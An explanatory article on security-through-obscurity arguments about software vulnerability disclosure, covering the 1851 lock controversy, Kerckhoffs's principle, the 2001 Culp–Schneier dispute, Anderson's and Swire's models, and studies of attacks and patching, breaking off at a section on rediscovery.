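# Security-through-obscurity arguments against software vulnerability disclosure

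## What is security through obscurity, and what are the ways to disclose a flaw?

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works or where its flaws are. Engineers mostly use the phrase as a criticism. It comes up mainly in a long dispute about disclosing vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let someone do what the system should prevent. Vendors, the companies that make the products, have often argued that publishing these flaws endangers users. Many researchers who find the flaws reply that hiding them is more dangerous. The dispute has led to lawsuits, industry procedures and changes in the law, and AI developers now face a version of it when outsiders discover ways to make their models misbehave.

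### The life of a flaw

Much of the disagreement is about timing, so this section follows one invented flaw from start to finish. A company sells a program that small firms use to open invoices. A programmer has set aside room for 200 characters of each invoice's title but forgotten to check that the title fits. A longer title overwrites neighbouring memory, and someone who chooses the extra characters carefully can make the program run their own instructions.

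The flaw reaches customers in March, with version 4. From then on, every customer runs a program that an attacker could take over, but nobody knows it, not even the company. The date a flaw was introduced is hard to recover even in hindsight. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to reconstruct the histories of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of attacks. The public records listed the affected versions of a product but not the date the flaw was introduced.

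In October a security consultant finds the flaw, though a criminal or an intelligence agency could have found it instead. The *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that vendors are not the only ones who find flaws in their products. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and vendors deal with each other. The consultant writes an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. This one is an invoice that opens the computer's calculator. It is called a proof of concept because it does no harm and only shows that the flaw is real. A criminal could keep the invoice's overlong title and replace the calculator with something that steals passwords.

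The flaw is now a zero-day, meaning that someone outside the vendor knows of it and no patch exists. According to RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. Criminals, militaries, governments and professional security testers all use such flaws. Customers have had no warning, and whoever knows of the flaw could use it against them.

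The consultant reports the flaw to the vendor in November. The vendor is the only party that can repair the program, but its customers are no safer than they were the day before. Outsiders rarely see this stage. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could not find when anyone told the vendor, or when the vendor replied, for any of their 3,758 cases.

In January the company releases a patch, which protects the customers who install it. The others may be in more danger than before, because anyone can now compare the old program with the new one to find the mistake. This stage can last a long time on Android phones, which run a modified version of Linux and receive Linux fixes well after those fixes become public. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) had AI agents start from these public fixes and obtained working exploits for 17 flaws. Across the eight pairings of flaw and phone model that got a patch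 during the study, the fix reached Google's Pixel phones a median of 181 days after it appeared in Linux.

Installation, the last stage, happens one machine at a time. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes a computer as hardened when it has every security correction, vulnerable when it lacks at least one, and compromised once an attack has succeeded. In the paper's three case studies, systems often stayed vulnerable long after a fix was available.

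Disclosure does not always follow this order. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which looked at Java libraries, found developers making "silent" fixes that correct a flaw without mentioning security, so maintainers of projects that depend on the library see no reason to update quickly. It also found 106 vulnerabilities that appeared in the public US National Vulnerability Database before users could install a corrected release.

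Two more events, the publication of an exploit and an attack using one, can happen at almost any point in the sequence. Even specialists can confuse the two. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy discovered that one of their data collectors had been logging published exploits as attacks, an error that accounted for 40% of the attack dates in their first count. The distinction matters because people disagree about whether publication leads to attacks.

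Bruce Schneier (2000), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, called this whole period the "window of exposure". The following year, in *Crypto-Gram* (2001), he described it as a graph of danger against time, where the goal is to reduce the area under the curve. The curve never quite returns to zero. In these terms, both camps want the same result. Supporters of secrecy try to keep the curve low, possibly for years, while supporters of publication accept a peak in the hope that the danger will pass sooner.

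### The lock controversy of 1851

People in Victorian London had this argument about locks. Alfred Charles Hobbs came from the United States to the Great Exhibition of 1851 to represent Day & Newell, a New York lock maker, and stayed to set up his own lock company, according to the Chubb Archive's *The Aubin Trophy*. He therefore had a commercial interest in the argument. The fullest account, Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), also comes from his side. Hobbs corrected the proofs, although the editor, Charles Tomlinson, invited the rival firms to contribute and printed their letters in full.

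On 22 July 1851, before eleven witnesses, Hobbs opened a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster in 25 minutes and locked it again in seven. He had invited the makers, but nobody from the firm attended. He then spent 51 hours over 16 days opening a padlock that Bramah had kept in its shop window for years, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Three arbitrators awarded him the money.

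The Bramah padlock had eighteen sliders, and the right key pushed each one to its own depth. Trying every combination would have taken several lifetimes. Hobbs instead kept steady pressure on the mechanism, as if to open it, and felt for a slider that resisted more than the others. He moved that one until it stopped binding, then looked for the next. Because he could solve the sliders one by one, the enormous number of possible keys gave little protection.

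Bramah protested that nobody had watched Hobbs at work, and that he had screwed an apparatus to the surrounding wood that a burglar could not have fixed to an iron door unnoticed. The padlock was also some forty years old, with soft iron sliders and a keyhole three times too large. The Exhibition's own jury doubted that opening a lock under such unusual conditions proved it insecure. These objections were reasonable, since a burglar would rarely have 16 days alone with a lock. Even so, Bramah told Tomlinson that it had since corrected the defects, and Chubb brought out three improved designs.

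Hobbs and Dodd thought the worry about discussing lock-picking in public was misplaced, because "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more about picking than any book could teach them. The method was not new. Decades earlier, someone had advertised in the newspapers, offering to pick Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys, and the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had printed an explanation of the technique nearly twenty years before the Exhibition. Within days or weeks of the technique's discovery, a Bramah employee named Russell had devised a countermeasure, false notches in the sliders, which slowed Hobbs down in 1851 but did not stop him.

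*Fraser's Magazine* drew the opposite conclusion from that last fact. In 1852 it remarked that very few people had known of the encyclopaedia article, "fortunately for our safes and strong boxes", and that Hobbs had now taught every lock-picker in England. Even the *Treatise* withholds one method. It praises a new lock by E. B. Denison and mentions that a dexterous thief with access to the open lock might be able to make a false key, but it does not explain how, because "for obvious reasons, it is not advisable to publish" the method.

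### Kerckhoffs's principle

The rule that people now quote against obscurity comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant secrecy of the physical part of the system, its tables, codebooks and machines. He expressly excluded the key, which the sender and receiver share and which turns the scrambled text back into a message.

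Kerckhoffs's reason was that an army has to give its codebook to many people, and the enemy might capture a copy in any engagement. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He also thought that officers would keep making mistakes with good ciphers until they learned to break bad ones. Teaching them this meant publishing the weaknesses of systems that were popular at the time. He denied that this made him a bad citizen, since foreign enemies might one day find and use the same weaknesses themselves.

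Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) turned the rule into a mathematical assumption. Shannon defines a cipher as a family of transformations. The sender picks one, Tᵢ, and applies it to the message M to get the cryptogram E = TᵢM. The key is the choice of i. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each choice, but not which choice the sender made.

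Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the cipher system, although real codebreakers often do not. He defended this assumption in two ways. First, uncertainty about the system can be treated as part of the key. If the sender secretly chooses among three types of cipher with equally many keys each, the enemy has three times as many possibilities to consider, whereas adding one random letter to the key would multiply them by 26. Second, he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because one must expect the enemy to work the system out eventually.

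A large number of possible keys doesn't guarantee security. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but Shannon estimated that about thirty intercepted letters of an English message are enough to leave only one plausible solution. Hobbs had shown much the same thing about locks by picking a padlock with a needle.

### Secret keys and secret flaws

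Every lock and cipher needs some secret, so the objection to obscurity is about what happens when the secret gets out, not about secrecy itself. Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* points to an often forgotten clause in Kerckhoffs's third requirement, which says that users must be able to change the key whenever they wish.

The lock that Hobbs was promoting, for example, had a key with movable bits. When the owner rearranged them and locked the door, the lock in effect became a new one, so the owner could recover from the theft of a key. A thief with a six-bit key still had 720 arrangements to try, and a locksmith who had copied such a key needed almost seven hours to find the right one. Trying every arrangement of fifteen bits, at one a minute, would take about two and a half million years.

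Unlike a key, a design is the same in every copy, and anyone, including a thief, can buy a copy and take it apart. The owner cannot change the design quickly. A flaw is an even more unusual secret because nobody chose it, the vendor may not know it exists, and whoever finds it cannot tell how many others already have. The closest equivalent to changing the key is patching every copy in use.

Kerckhoffs's principle advises designers to build a system as though attackers already knew its design. A designer can follow this advice and still keep the design secret as an extra obstacle. The principle does not settle whether someone who finds a flaw like the one in the invoice program should publish it when thousands of people are using the product and nobody has yet fixed it.

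### Three courses open to a finder

In October, the consultant has a working proof of concept and the company has heard nothing. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes a range of options, including variants such as telling only the vendor's customers, but the main ones are silence, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure.

If the finder of a flaw tells no one, attackers who have not found it learn nothing, but those who have can keep using it. Some finders stay silent in the hope that nobody malicious will find the same flaw. Others have signed a confidentiality agreement, and governments sometimes keep zero-days secret for use in their own operations. The company avoids bad press but cannot fix the flaw unless its own staff find it, and customers cannot take precautions against a flaw they don't know about. CERT/CC notes that it is hard to establish how often silence ends well, because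 these cases are by definition hidden.

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a vulnerability without waiting for the vendor to fix it, typically with a proof of concept. Attackers get instructions that some of them lacked. Customers get a warning without a patch, but if they read it in time, they can refuse invoices from strangers for a few weeks or buy a different program. Other researchers can check the claim. The vendor may learn of the problem at the same time as everyone else, and has to write its patch in a hurry while its customers watch. Some open-source projects choose to disclose their own flaws this way so that as many people as possible can examine the problem and test the fix.

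Under coordinated disclosure, the consultant reports the flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. Vendors earlier called this "responsible disclosure", which implies that other approaches are irresponsible. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists the two separately and uses the older term where the reporter sets the timetable and expects the vendor to adapt. Coordinated disclosure gives the company time to write and test a patch. Customers learn of the flaw and receive the patch at about the same time, but until then they know no more than if the consultant had stayed silent. Attackers also learn the details, but by then the details are useful only against people who have not updated. The consultant can slow attackers further by delaying the release of the proof of concept.

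Many finders set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they will publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. If the vendor alone decides the date, the flaw may never become public. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls that arrangement discretionary disclosure and reports that most bug bounties, the programs that pay finders for reporting flaws, still require it.

The decision to wait also depends on a guess about who else knows of the flaw. Keeping it secret from November to January does customers very little harm if only the consultant has found it, but if a criminal found it in September, the criminal can still use it to break in during those weeks.

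## Why do vendors say that publishing flaws endangers users, and what is the reply?

In the year before October 2001, several computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread across the internet and did billions of dollars in damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, partly blamed security researchers. He named five worms: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each exploited a vulnerability for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published file names and code.

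Culp wanted researchers who found flaws to tell the vendor privately and, once a patch was ready, to publish which products were affected, how much harm an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. He did not ask them to stop looking for flaws. He called it "information anarchy" to publish instructions for an exploit with no regard to who might use them. In an interview published as *Security woes* (Lemos, 2001), he called for self-restraint and said Microsoft was not seeking laws against exploit code.

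Marcus Ranum had made a harsher version of the case in July 2000, in a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Lemos (2000) reported in *Silence the best security policy* that Ranum called people who wrote hacking tools "weapons dealers" and said full disclosure was creating armies of "script kiddies", people who run attack tools they could not have written. Ranum's company sold software for detecting break-ins, so he was not defending a flawed product of his own. In his magazine column, *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), he also wrote that vendors should be held accountable if they knowingly sold software that put customers at risk.

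Neither of them sets the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

- Most attackers do not already know about the flaw.
- Publication makes attacks cheaper.
- The vendor will fix the flaw without publicity.
- Users cannot protect themselves with the published details.

### Do attackers already know?

Elias Levy had answered part of this two months before Culp's essay appeared. He moderated Bugtraq, the mailing list where many researchers published flaws. Critics were blaming eEye, a security company, for the Code Red worm because it had described in detail the flaw that the worm exploited in IIS, Microsoft's web server. Levy (2001), in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, replied that Code Red was based on an earlier worm, which exploited a different IIS flaw whose details nobody had published.

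One worm proves that attackers can exploit a flaw without published details, but not that they usually do. Ranum argued in his ;login: column that publishing a flaw informs a great many attackers at once but tells defenders little that they would not have learned anyway. He reasoned that the people who publish flaws are often the ones who discovered them, and that if any criminals already know, there are usually only a few. Defenders, he added, have their own sources and tend to hear about a flaw soon after it starts to circulate.

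Brian Martin, writing as Jericho, described a different sequence in *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue* (Jericho, 2001), in which an exploit typically starts with one author, passes to a few friends, leaks to wider circles of hackers and only then appears on Bugtraq. If so, publication mostly informs people outside those circles. Neither he nor Ranum gave any figures.

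Readers of Bruce Schneier's blog argued about the same point in 2007, in the comments on his post *Debating Full Disclosure*. One suggested that secrecy would be better when nobody seems to be using a flaw until a researcher publishes it and a teenager causes havoc. Another replied that nobody could know the flaw had been unused, since a professional might have used it once against a bank, which might have kept quiet. Worms are easier to notice than careful thefts, so evidence like Culp's, which relies on famous attacks, will make publication look more dangerous than it is.

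Secrecy also fails if anyone who knows the details leaks them. Some people had proposed that vendors and security companies share full details within a closed group and tell the public only that a flaw existed. Levy thought such a group would leak, as smaller ones had, and listed three flaws whose details had reached the hacker underground. He added that CERT's Internet Security Alliance sold early notice for $2,500 a year, and that in theory any criminal with a business name, a P.O. box and a website could buy it.

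### How much does publication help attackers?

In *Full Disclosure* (2001), his reply to Culp, Schneier conceded that turning a flaw into an automatic tool increases the danger by orders of magnitude, because people with no skill can use the tool and copy it for free. He agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits is irresponsible and possibly criminal. But he defended research papers and demonstration code, while admitting that a demonstration is hard to distinguish from a weapon. L0phtCrack, for example, began as a hacker's tool for breaking weak passwords, and its makers later sold a version to network administrators for testing passwords on their own networks.

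Levy argued that Code Red exploited the flaw by a different and more sophisticated method than the one eEye had described. He accepted that eEye's announcement had probably prompted someone to write the worm, but saw no sign that the details had helped. Microsoft's own advisory about the same flaw was just as likely to have been the trigger. Levy's account contradicts Culp's claim that all five worms copied published techniques, but only for Code Red. It also raises a problem for Culp's proposal, because an advisory of the kind Culp approved of might have prompted the same attack.

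The worms are also weaker evidence than they look because, by Culp's own account, vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. The worms hit people who had not installed the patches. They may show that detailed exploits are dangerous even after a patch exists, but they cannot show what happens when someone publishes a flaw before there is one.

Microsoft (2015) stated that when finders report flaws privately to software vendors, attackers exploit almost none of them before a fix is available, and that flaws published without a fix have a far worse record. This is the right comparison, but attacks that use unpublished flaws are harder to recognise, so some may be missing from the count.

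### Will the vendor fix the flaw without publicity?

Schneier thought this was the weakest part of the case for secrecy. In *Debating Full Disclosure* he argued that a flaw is largely an externality for a software company, because its customers suffer the break-in while the company suffers mainly from bad press. Keeping the flaw quiet is a cheaper way to avoid bad press than fixing it, but publication removes that option.

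According to Schneier, CERT long refused to publish a flaw until the vendor had a fix, so vendors had no reason to hurry and many flaws went unfixed for years. Researchers then began announcing that flaws existed without giving details, and companies dismissed them as "theoretical". Schneier argued that only working exploit code ended these denials, and that outsiders also needed it to check that a patch worked.

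In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, recalled vendors who kept quiet about flaws and released patches only when forced to, for example by television coverage. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

Jericho compared two of Microsoft's repairs from around the time of Culp's essay. After a researcher published an exploit for Passport, Microsoft's online login service, the company dealt with the problem in two days. It had ten weeks to patch a networking feature in Windows, and the patch crashed some customers' machines. The comparison is not quite fair, because Microsoft ran Passport itself and could turn it off while it worked on a fix, whereas the Windows patch had to work on other people's computers.

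One of the vendors' best arguments is that publishing a flaw may produce a faster patch but a worse one. Miller (2007), a director of Microsoft's security response centre, explained that the company has to reproduce a flaw on every supported platform, search the surrounding code for similar mistakes and test the update before releasing it. When someone publishes the details, exploits can follow within days or even hours, and the vendor has to take shortcuts. Each update costs money to install for a business with thousands of servers, so it would rather have one thorough patch than several hurried ones.

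This is a good reason to give vendors time, but it doesn't mean they will use that time well if nobody is waiting to publish. Schneier was happy for researchers to give a vendor a few weeks' notice, provided they then published as promised. He thought private reporting worked only as long as full disclosure remained a threat.

Ranum doubted that the threat of publication achieved much. Careful vendors would issue patches anyway, he wrote in 2000, and careless ones would ignore the embarrassment. Microsoft had sometimes patched quickly, yet it had left the Windows login system so weak that L0phtCrack still broke it easily. In *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (2007), Ranum added that the rate of new vulnerabilities looked roughly constant after ten years of public shaming. One of Schneier's readers sensibly replied that publication may still force a company to fix its current product, even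 if it doesn't make the next one safer.

### Can users protect themselves with the details?

Culp compared a system administrator to someone with a headache, who can take an aspirin without knowing what causes headaches. Administrators fix most flaws with a patch and a few by changing settings, and neither requires knowing how the exploit works. Publicity also didn't seem to frighten people into patching, since so few had done so when the worms arrived. Ranum cited a survey by the security researcher Dan Farmer in which over 60% of websites ran server software with documented holes. Ranum also pointed out that even a diligent user cannot read Bugtraq 24 hours a day.

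The companies that make security tools can use the details of a flaw, even if most users probably can't. Levy noted that few makers of vulnerability scanners and intrusion detectors had updated their products to recognise the earlier IIS flaw, whose details had not been published. Jericho pointed out that researchers often included a temporary fix in their announcements, such as a safer setting or a pattern to watch for in network traffic. Schneier was also thinking of buyers, who can't choose sensibly between two products without knowing the flaws in each.

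Ranum replied that a scanner does not have to break into a machine to test it, and could instead report that a program needs upgrading. This works once the vendor has acknowledged the flaw and released an upgrade. Before then, the person who found the flaw may be customers' only source of advice. For that situation, Ranum suggested that researchers who really wanted to help would warn people two or three weeks before releasing an exploit, to give them time to turn the program off.

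The low rate of patching also creates a problem for Culp's argument. If customers take a year to install a patch, the flaw must stay secret for a year after the patch's release to protect them, but anyone can find the flaw during that time by studying the patch. Ranum's solution was to stop relying on users to install patches. In a follow-up talk, *Script Kiddiez Suck*, he predicted that software would soon update itself and that the dispute would be over in five years.

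### Anderson's symmetry result

These exchanges don't settle whether openness generally helps attackers or defenders more. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson analyzed a version of that question mathematically: whether a system is safer if outsiders can read its source code. He found that under standard assumptions, access to the source code makes no difference.

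Suppose that a program has many bugs and that bug number i causes a failure in a random test with a small probability pᵢ. Testers remove each bug when they find it. The chance that bug i survives t tests is about e^(−pᵢt), so the chance that the next test fails is

Σ pᵢe^(−pᵢt) ≈ K/t,

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. The approximation holds over a wide range of t. It means that reliability improves only in proportion to the testing: to halve the failure rate, testers have to double the total number of tests.

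If hiding the source code makes each bug λ times harder to find, every pᵢ becomes pᵢ/λ, and the sum becomes (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), which is still K/t. If λ is 5, for example, 10,000 hours of testing are only as effective as 2,000 hours with the source open, which leaves the program with five times the failure rate it would otherwise have had. But the attacker also needs five times as long to find a bug, so the two effects cancel.

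The result concerns access to a system's workings, not the publication of a single known flaw. Still, it challenges both sides of the wider argument, since supporters of openness tend to count only the bugs that friendly readers will find, and supporters of secrecy only those that hostile readers will find.

Anderson did not think real systems were in balance. His proof assumes that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. The participants in the disclosure dispute deny the last assumption. Schneier complained that vendors do not write patches promptly, and Culp complained that customers do not install them. During such delays, an attacker who learns of a flaw has an advantage that the equation leaves out.

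Bugs may also be related, so publishing one can lead people to others. The specialised processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had existed for about 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Someone who agrees with Culp could say that obscurity had protected the banks for two decades, while Schneier's side could reply that it had let them rely all that time on a design that could not withstand inspection.

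Openness may also improve the code, because programmers may write more carefully when they expect strangers to read their work. But a closed system could have the advantage if it attracts more hostile testers. Such testers, including competitors and ambitious students, often find more flaws than the vendor's paid evaluators. Anderson thought Windows might attract more of them than Linux, partly because a Windows exploit gives access to more machines.

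Large numbers of rare bugs favour the attacker whether the system is open or closed. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug, and will find it after about 1,000 hours of testing. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, so there is roughly a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

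Anderson credited Eric Rescorla with what may be the best theoretical argument that vendors have. If a program contains very many independent bugs, finding and fixing one hardly makes it harder to attack, while announcing the bug makes every unpatched copy trivially easy to attack. Disclosure could then do more harm than good even with a patch ready. The argument depends on how many bugs there are and how often attackers find the same ones as researchers, both of which people can measure.

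### Swire's model of when hiding works

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, asked why soldiers value secrecy while computer experts mock it. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, began with the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but it will not stop the second if the first escaped, shouted a warning, or had friends watching.

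Swire concluded from this that how well hiding works depends on how many times attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they share what they learn. Hiding works best against a single attack that teaches the attacker nothing. A defender can try to recreate those conditions by digging new pits and filling in old ones between attacks. Hidden cameras stay useful longer than pits because an intruder can walk past one without learning that it is there.

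Software sold in shops meets none of the three conditions. Swire imagined a program with twelve possible routes for an attack, eleven of which freeze the program permanently. An attacker with a single copy would be taking a serious risk, but one who can copy the program freely will try the routes one by one and post the answer online, much as video-game players share the way past a difficult level. The company also has trouble warning users without alerting attackers, because it may have to reach millions of people to get a patch installed.

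Dave Aitel (2004), a security researcher, objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary, so there is no such thing as a first attack on software. Swire answered that this is not true of a program on somebody else's system, where the attacker may not have continuous access. Applying his three conditions can therefore lead to different conclusions about a program that customers install and a service that the vendor runs.

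*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) turned the idea into a grid that rates how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Disclosing military secrets helps attackers a great deal and defenders very little, since an army can authenticate its own people and order them to improve their defences. Disclosure does more good when the defenders are scattered, unknown to one another and not under a common command. This describes Microsoft's customers in 2001 fairly well, although publishing an exploit before the patch would also help their attackers considerably. Adam Shostack, another security specialist, praised the work in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) but called it only "semi-mathematical", because it ranks its variables as high or low and gives no numbers. The model can explain why a flaw in a popular program is unlikely to stay secret for ever, but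 not whether it will stay secret for the ten weeks a vendor may need to write a patch.

### The vendor's reputation

Microsoft had an obvious interest in the argument that publishing flaws endangers users. Schneier pointed out that suppressing news of flaws is easier than fixing them, and that the research firm Gartner was then advising customers to abandon IIS because it was insecure. In *Microsofts Grand Security Plan* (2001), eWeek asked Culp whether the company wanted to limit its own exposure, and he called the suggestion "absolutely untrue".

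Culp may have been sincere, but a company would say that publication endangers its customers if this were true, and might well say the same if publication endangered only its sales. Customers therefore learn very little from the claim. Anderson suggested that this commercial interest can have an effect even without a company policy, because a manager who has assured a superior that a product is secure will be reluctant to announce a patch for it. He recalled a case in which vendors told customers that the attacks he and his colleagues had published were "not important", and the customers did nothing about them. Swire expected the bias to be worst in companies with monopoly power, which he thought would hide more than is good for society.

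The claim can be true even though vendors such as Microsoft have reputations to protect. Publishing an exploit can hurt both a company's reputation and its customers, and the worms hurt both. Researchers have interests as well. Ranum quoted an estimate by Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows security, that about seven in ten security alerts were personal or corporate marketing. Schneier and Levy both worked for security companies. Schneier was tired of firms that published flaws to sell their own products, but he said that a selfish motive "does not mean that the information is bad".

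A vendor's self-interest affects which of its statements deserve to be taken on trust. Anyone could compare the code of the five worms with the published exploits, as Levy did for Code Red, and Culp's motives would not affect the result. A vendor's account of what happened to the flaws in its private files is harder to check, because the vendor decides what outsiders can see.

In a follow-up talk, Ranum proposed a way around the distrust. A finder would notify both the vendor and a neutral third party. The third party would start a timer of perhaps 25 days and publicly list the affected product without describing the flaw. Vendors who ignored reports and finders who published early would each get a black mark on a public score sheet. Ranum thought the scheme could work but was not sure anyone would adopt it, because the people who dominated the discussion benefited too much from the existing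 arrangement.

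## What do measurements show about publication, attacks and patching?

The arguments of 2001 rested on individual cases, namely Culp's five worms and Levy's counterexample. Over the next fifteen years, researchers collected larger samples from antivirus logs, intrusion alerts, patch dates and bug trackers. None could run the cleanest experiment, which would randomly assign each new flaw to be published or hidden. They studied instead flaws that finders had already chosen to publish or report privately, and something about the flaw or the vendor may have influenced that choice.

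### Attacks before and after publication

A zero-day attack is hard to detect while it is happening because antivirus programs have not yet been set up to recognize it. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) therefore searched for past attacks in records from Symantec, the antivirus company where they worked. Symantec logged the programs, both harmless and malicious, that consenting customers had downloaded. The records began in February 2008 and covered 11 million computers.

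Bilge and Dumitras started from publicly known flaws in Windows and Windows software. They looked up the malicious files that Symantec had since linked to each flaw, then searched the log for the first download of any of those files. If that download came before the flaw was public, someone had been using a zero-day.

The study found 18 flaws that were attacked before they became public, and for 11 of them nobody had previously reported a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Two of the attacks already appear in the log's first weeks, so they may have started earlier. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 computers, and for eight they reached three or fewer.

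Attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 once the flaws were public. So Schneier's side was right that some attackers know about a flaw before publication, often for most of a year, and Culp's that many more join in afterwards.

The size of the jump is hard to interpret, though, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before publication and detections by antivirus software afterwards. Six of the 18 flaws also became public on the second Tuesday of a month, when Microsoft releases its regular patches. For those flaws, as for Culp's worms, the increase probably reflects attacks on customers who were slow to update. And unlike most newly published flaws, all 18 already had a working exploit for other criminals to copy.

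The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts knew about. In some cases the malicious file changed from copy to copy, and in others the exploit was inside a document, which the log did not record. Even a sample of 11 million machines could miss attacks on a handful of organisations. The study therefore understates how many zero-days attackers had. It also does not estimate what share of all flaws attackers know, because it began with flaws that someone had exploited.

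Attackers may also react to a publication date before it arrives. Bilge and Dumitras mention that the attackers who broke into the security company RSA in 2011 sent the same exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. They seem to have been getting what use they could from the exploit while it still worked.

### Full disclosure compared with private reporting

Culp and Schneier disagreed about the narrower question of whether a finder should publish at once or go to the vendor first. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that had become public in these two ways. They matched 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms to entries in the National Vulnerability Database. According to Siddharth Bhattacharya's summary of the paper, the alerts came from 2006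 and 2007, and the firms were all clients of one security company.

The approach came from research on how new products spread, with attackers in place of customers. One model estimated how quickly attacks on a flaw spread from firm to firm. A second, a Cox model, estimated the chance that a firm not yet attacked would suffer its first attack on a given day. A third estimated the number of attacks.

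Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, raised the daily risk of a first attack and increased the number of firms attacked. The total number of attacks was about the same either way, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws began and ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, found a slightly lower total under immediate disclosure.

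In LSE Business Review, they suggested that the attacks ended early because firms had put countermeasures in place sooner, so attackers gave up and moved to other flaws. They did not think their results proved that private reporting was better. Their explanation is plausible, but the faster defence is an inference, because the data covered attacks and not countermeasures.

The same number of attacks can also do different amounts of harm, because an attack in the first week reaches more unprotected machines than one in the twentieth. Full disclosure also spread the attacks over more victims. The effect was larger when many flaws came out at once, which suggests that attackers take advantage of times when security staff are busy. Mitra and Ransbotham added that early publication may hurt poorer and less sophisticated users more than others. A dentist's office, for example, probably can't use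 the warning the way a bank with a security team can.

But the alerts probably leave out many attacks on flaws that were still private, and so make private reporting look safer than it was, by an unknown amount.

### How soon attacks begin

A warning helps customers only if they have time to act on it. Bilge and Dumitras found that, of the flaws that attackers exploited after publication between 2008 and 2011, 42% were attacked within 30 days. They also cite a study by Stefan Frei in which 94% of exploits in public archives appeared within 30 days of disclosure, but many of those were proofs of concept that nobody used in a real attack.

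When attackers exploit a flaw, they now often start on or before the day it is published. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reported that this happened with roughly three in ten of the flaws it added to its list in 2025, up from just under a quarter in 2024.

Such figures count against publication only where the attack came afterwards and used the published details. An attack that came before publication cannot have been caused by it. In those cases secrecy had already failed, and publication at least told the victims about the flaw. The dates are also unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had trouble with a collector that logged published exploits as attacks, and such errors can easily make attackers look faster than they are.

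Exploits have become quicker to write. The skilled professionals whose records RAND studied needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit, and 71% of their exploits took a month or less. Shehada and Qian's AI agents built exploits for Android phones from public Linux fixes, which suggests that attackers will need less of that skill in future. Because the agents needed only the patch, the results also weaken the case for publishing a patch while withholding the details.

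### Do vendors patch faster under pressure?

Schneier's main claim was that vendors are slow to fix flaws nobody has heard of. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

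For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, the average wait is 100 days. Disclosure would raise the chance to about 2.5% and cut the average wait to 40 days. Arora and colleagues also found that open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies, and that vendors responded faster to more severe flaws.

This is good evidence against the premise that publicity is unnecessary, but not proof, because finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish. The true effect is larger than the estimate if they tend to publish when a vendor is ignoring them, since those vendors were already slow, and smaller if they tend to publish flaws that are easy to fix.

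Publicity does not always lead to a prompt patch, either. In Frei's data, both Microsoft and Apple had flaws that remained unpatched 180 days after disclosure. Rushing a patch may also cause problems, as Miller argued on Microsoft's behalf. Bilge and Dumitras mention a 2002 study in which more than 10% of security patches contained bugs. That supports Miller's point that patches need testing, but a comparison of rushed and unrushed patches would be much stronger evidence.

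### How often do two people find the same flaw?

In 2017 two research groups tried to measure the chance of rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw, and got rather different results.

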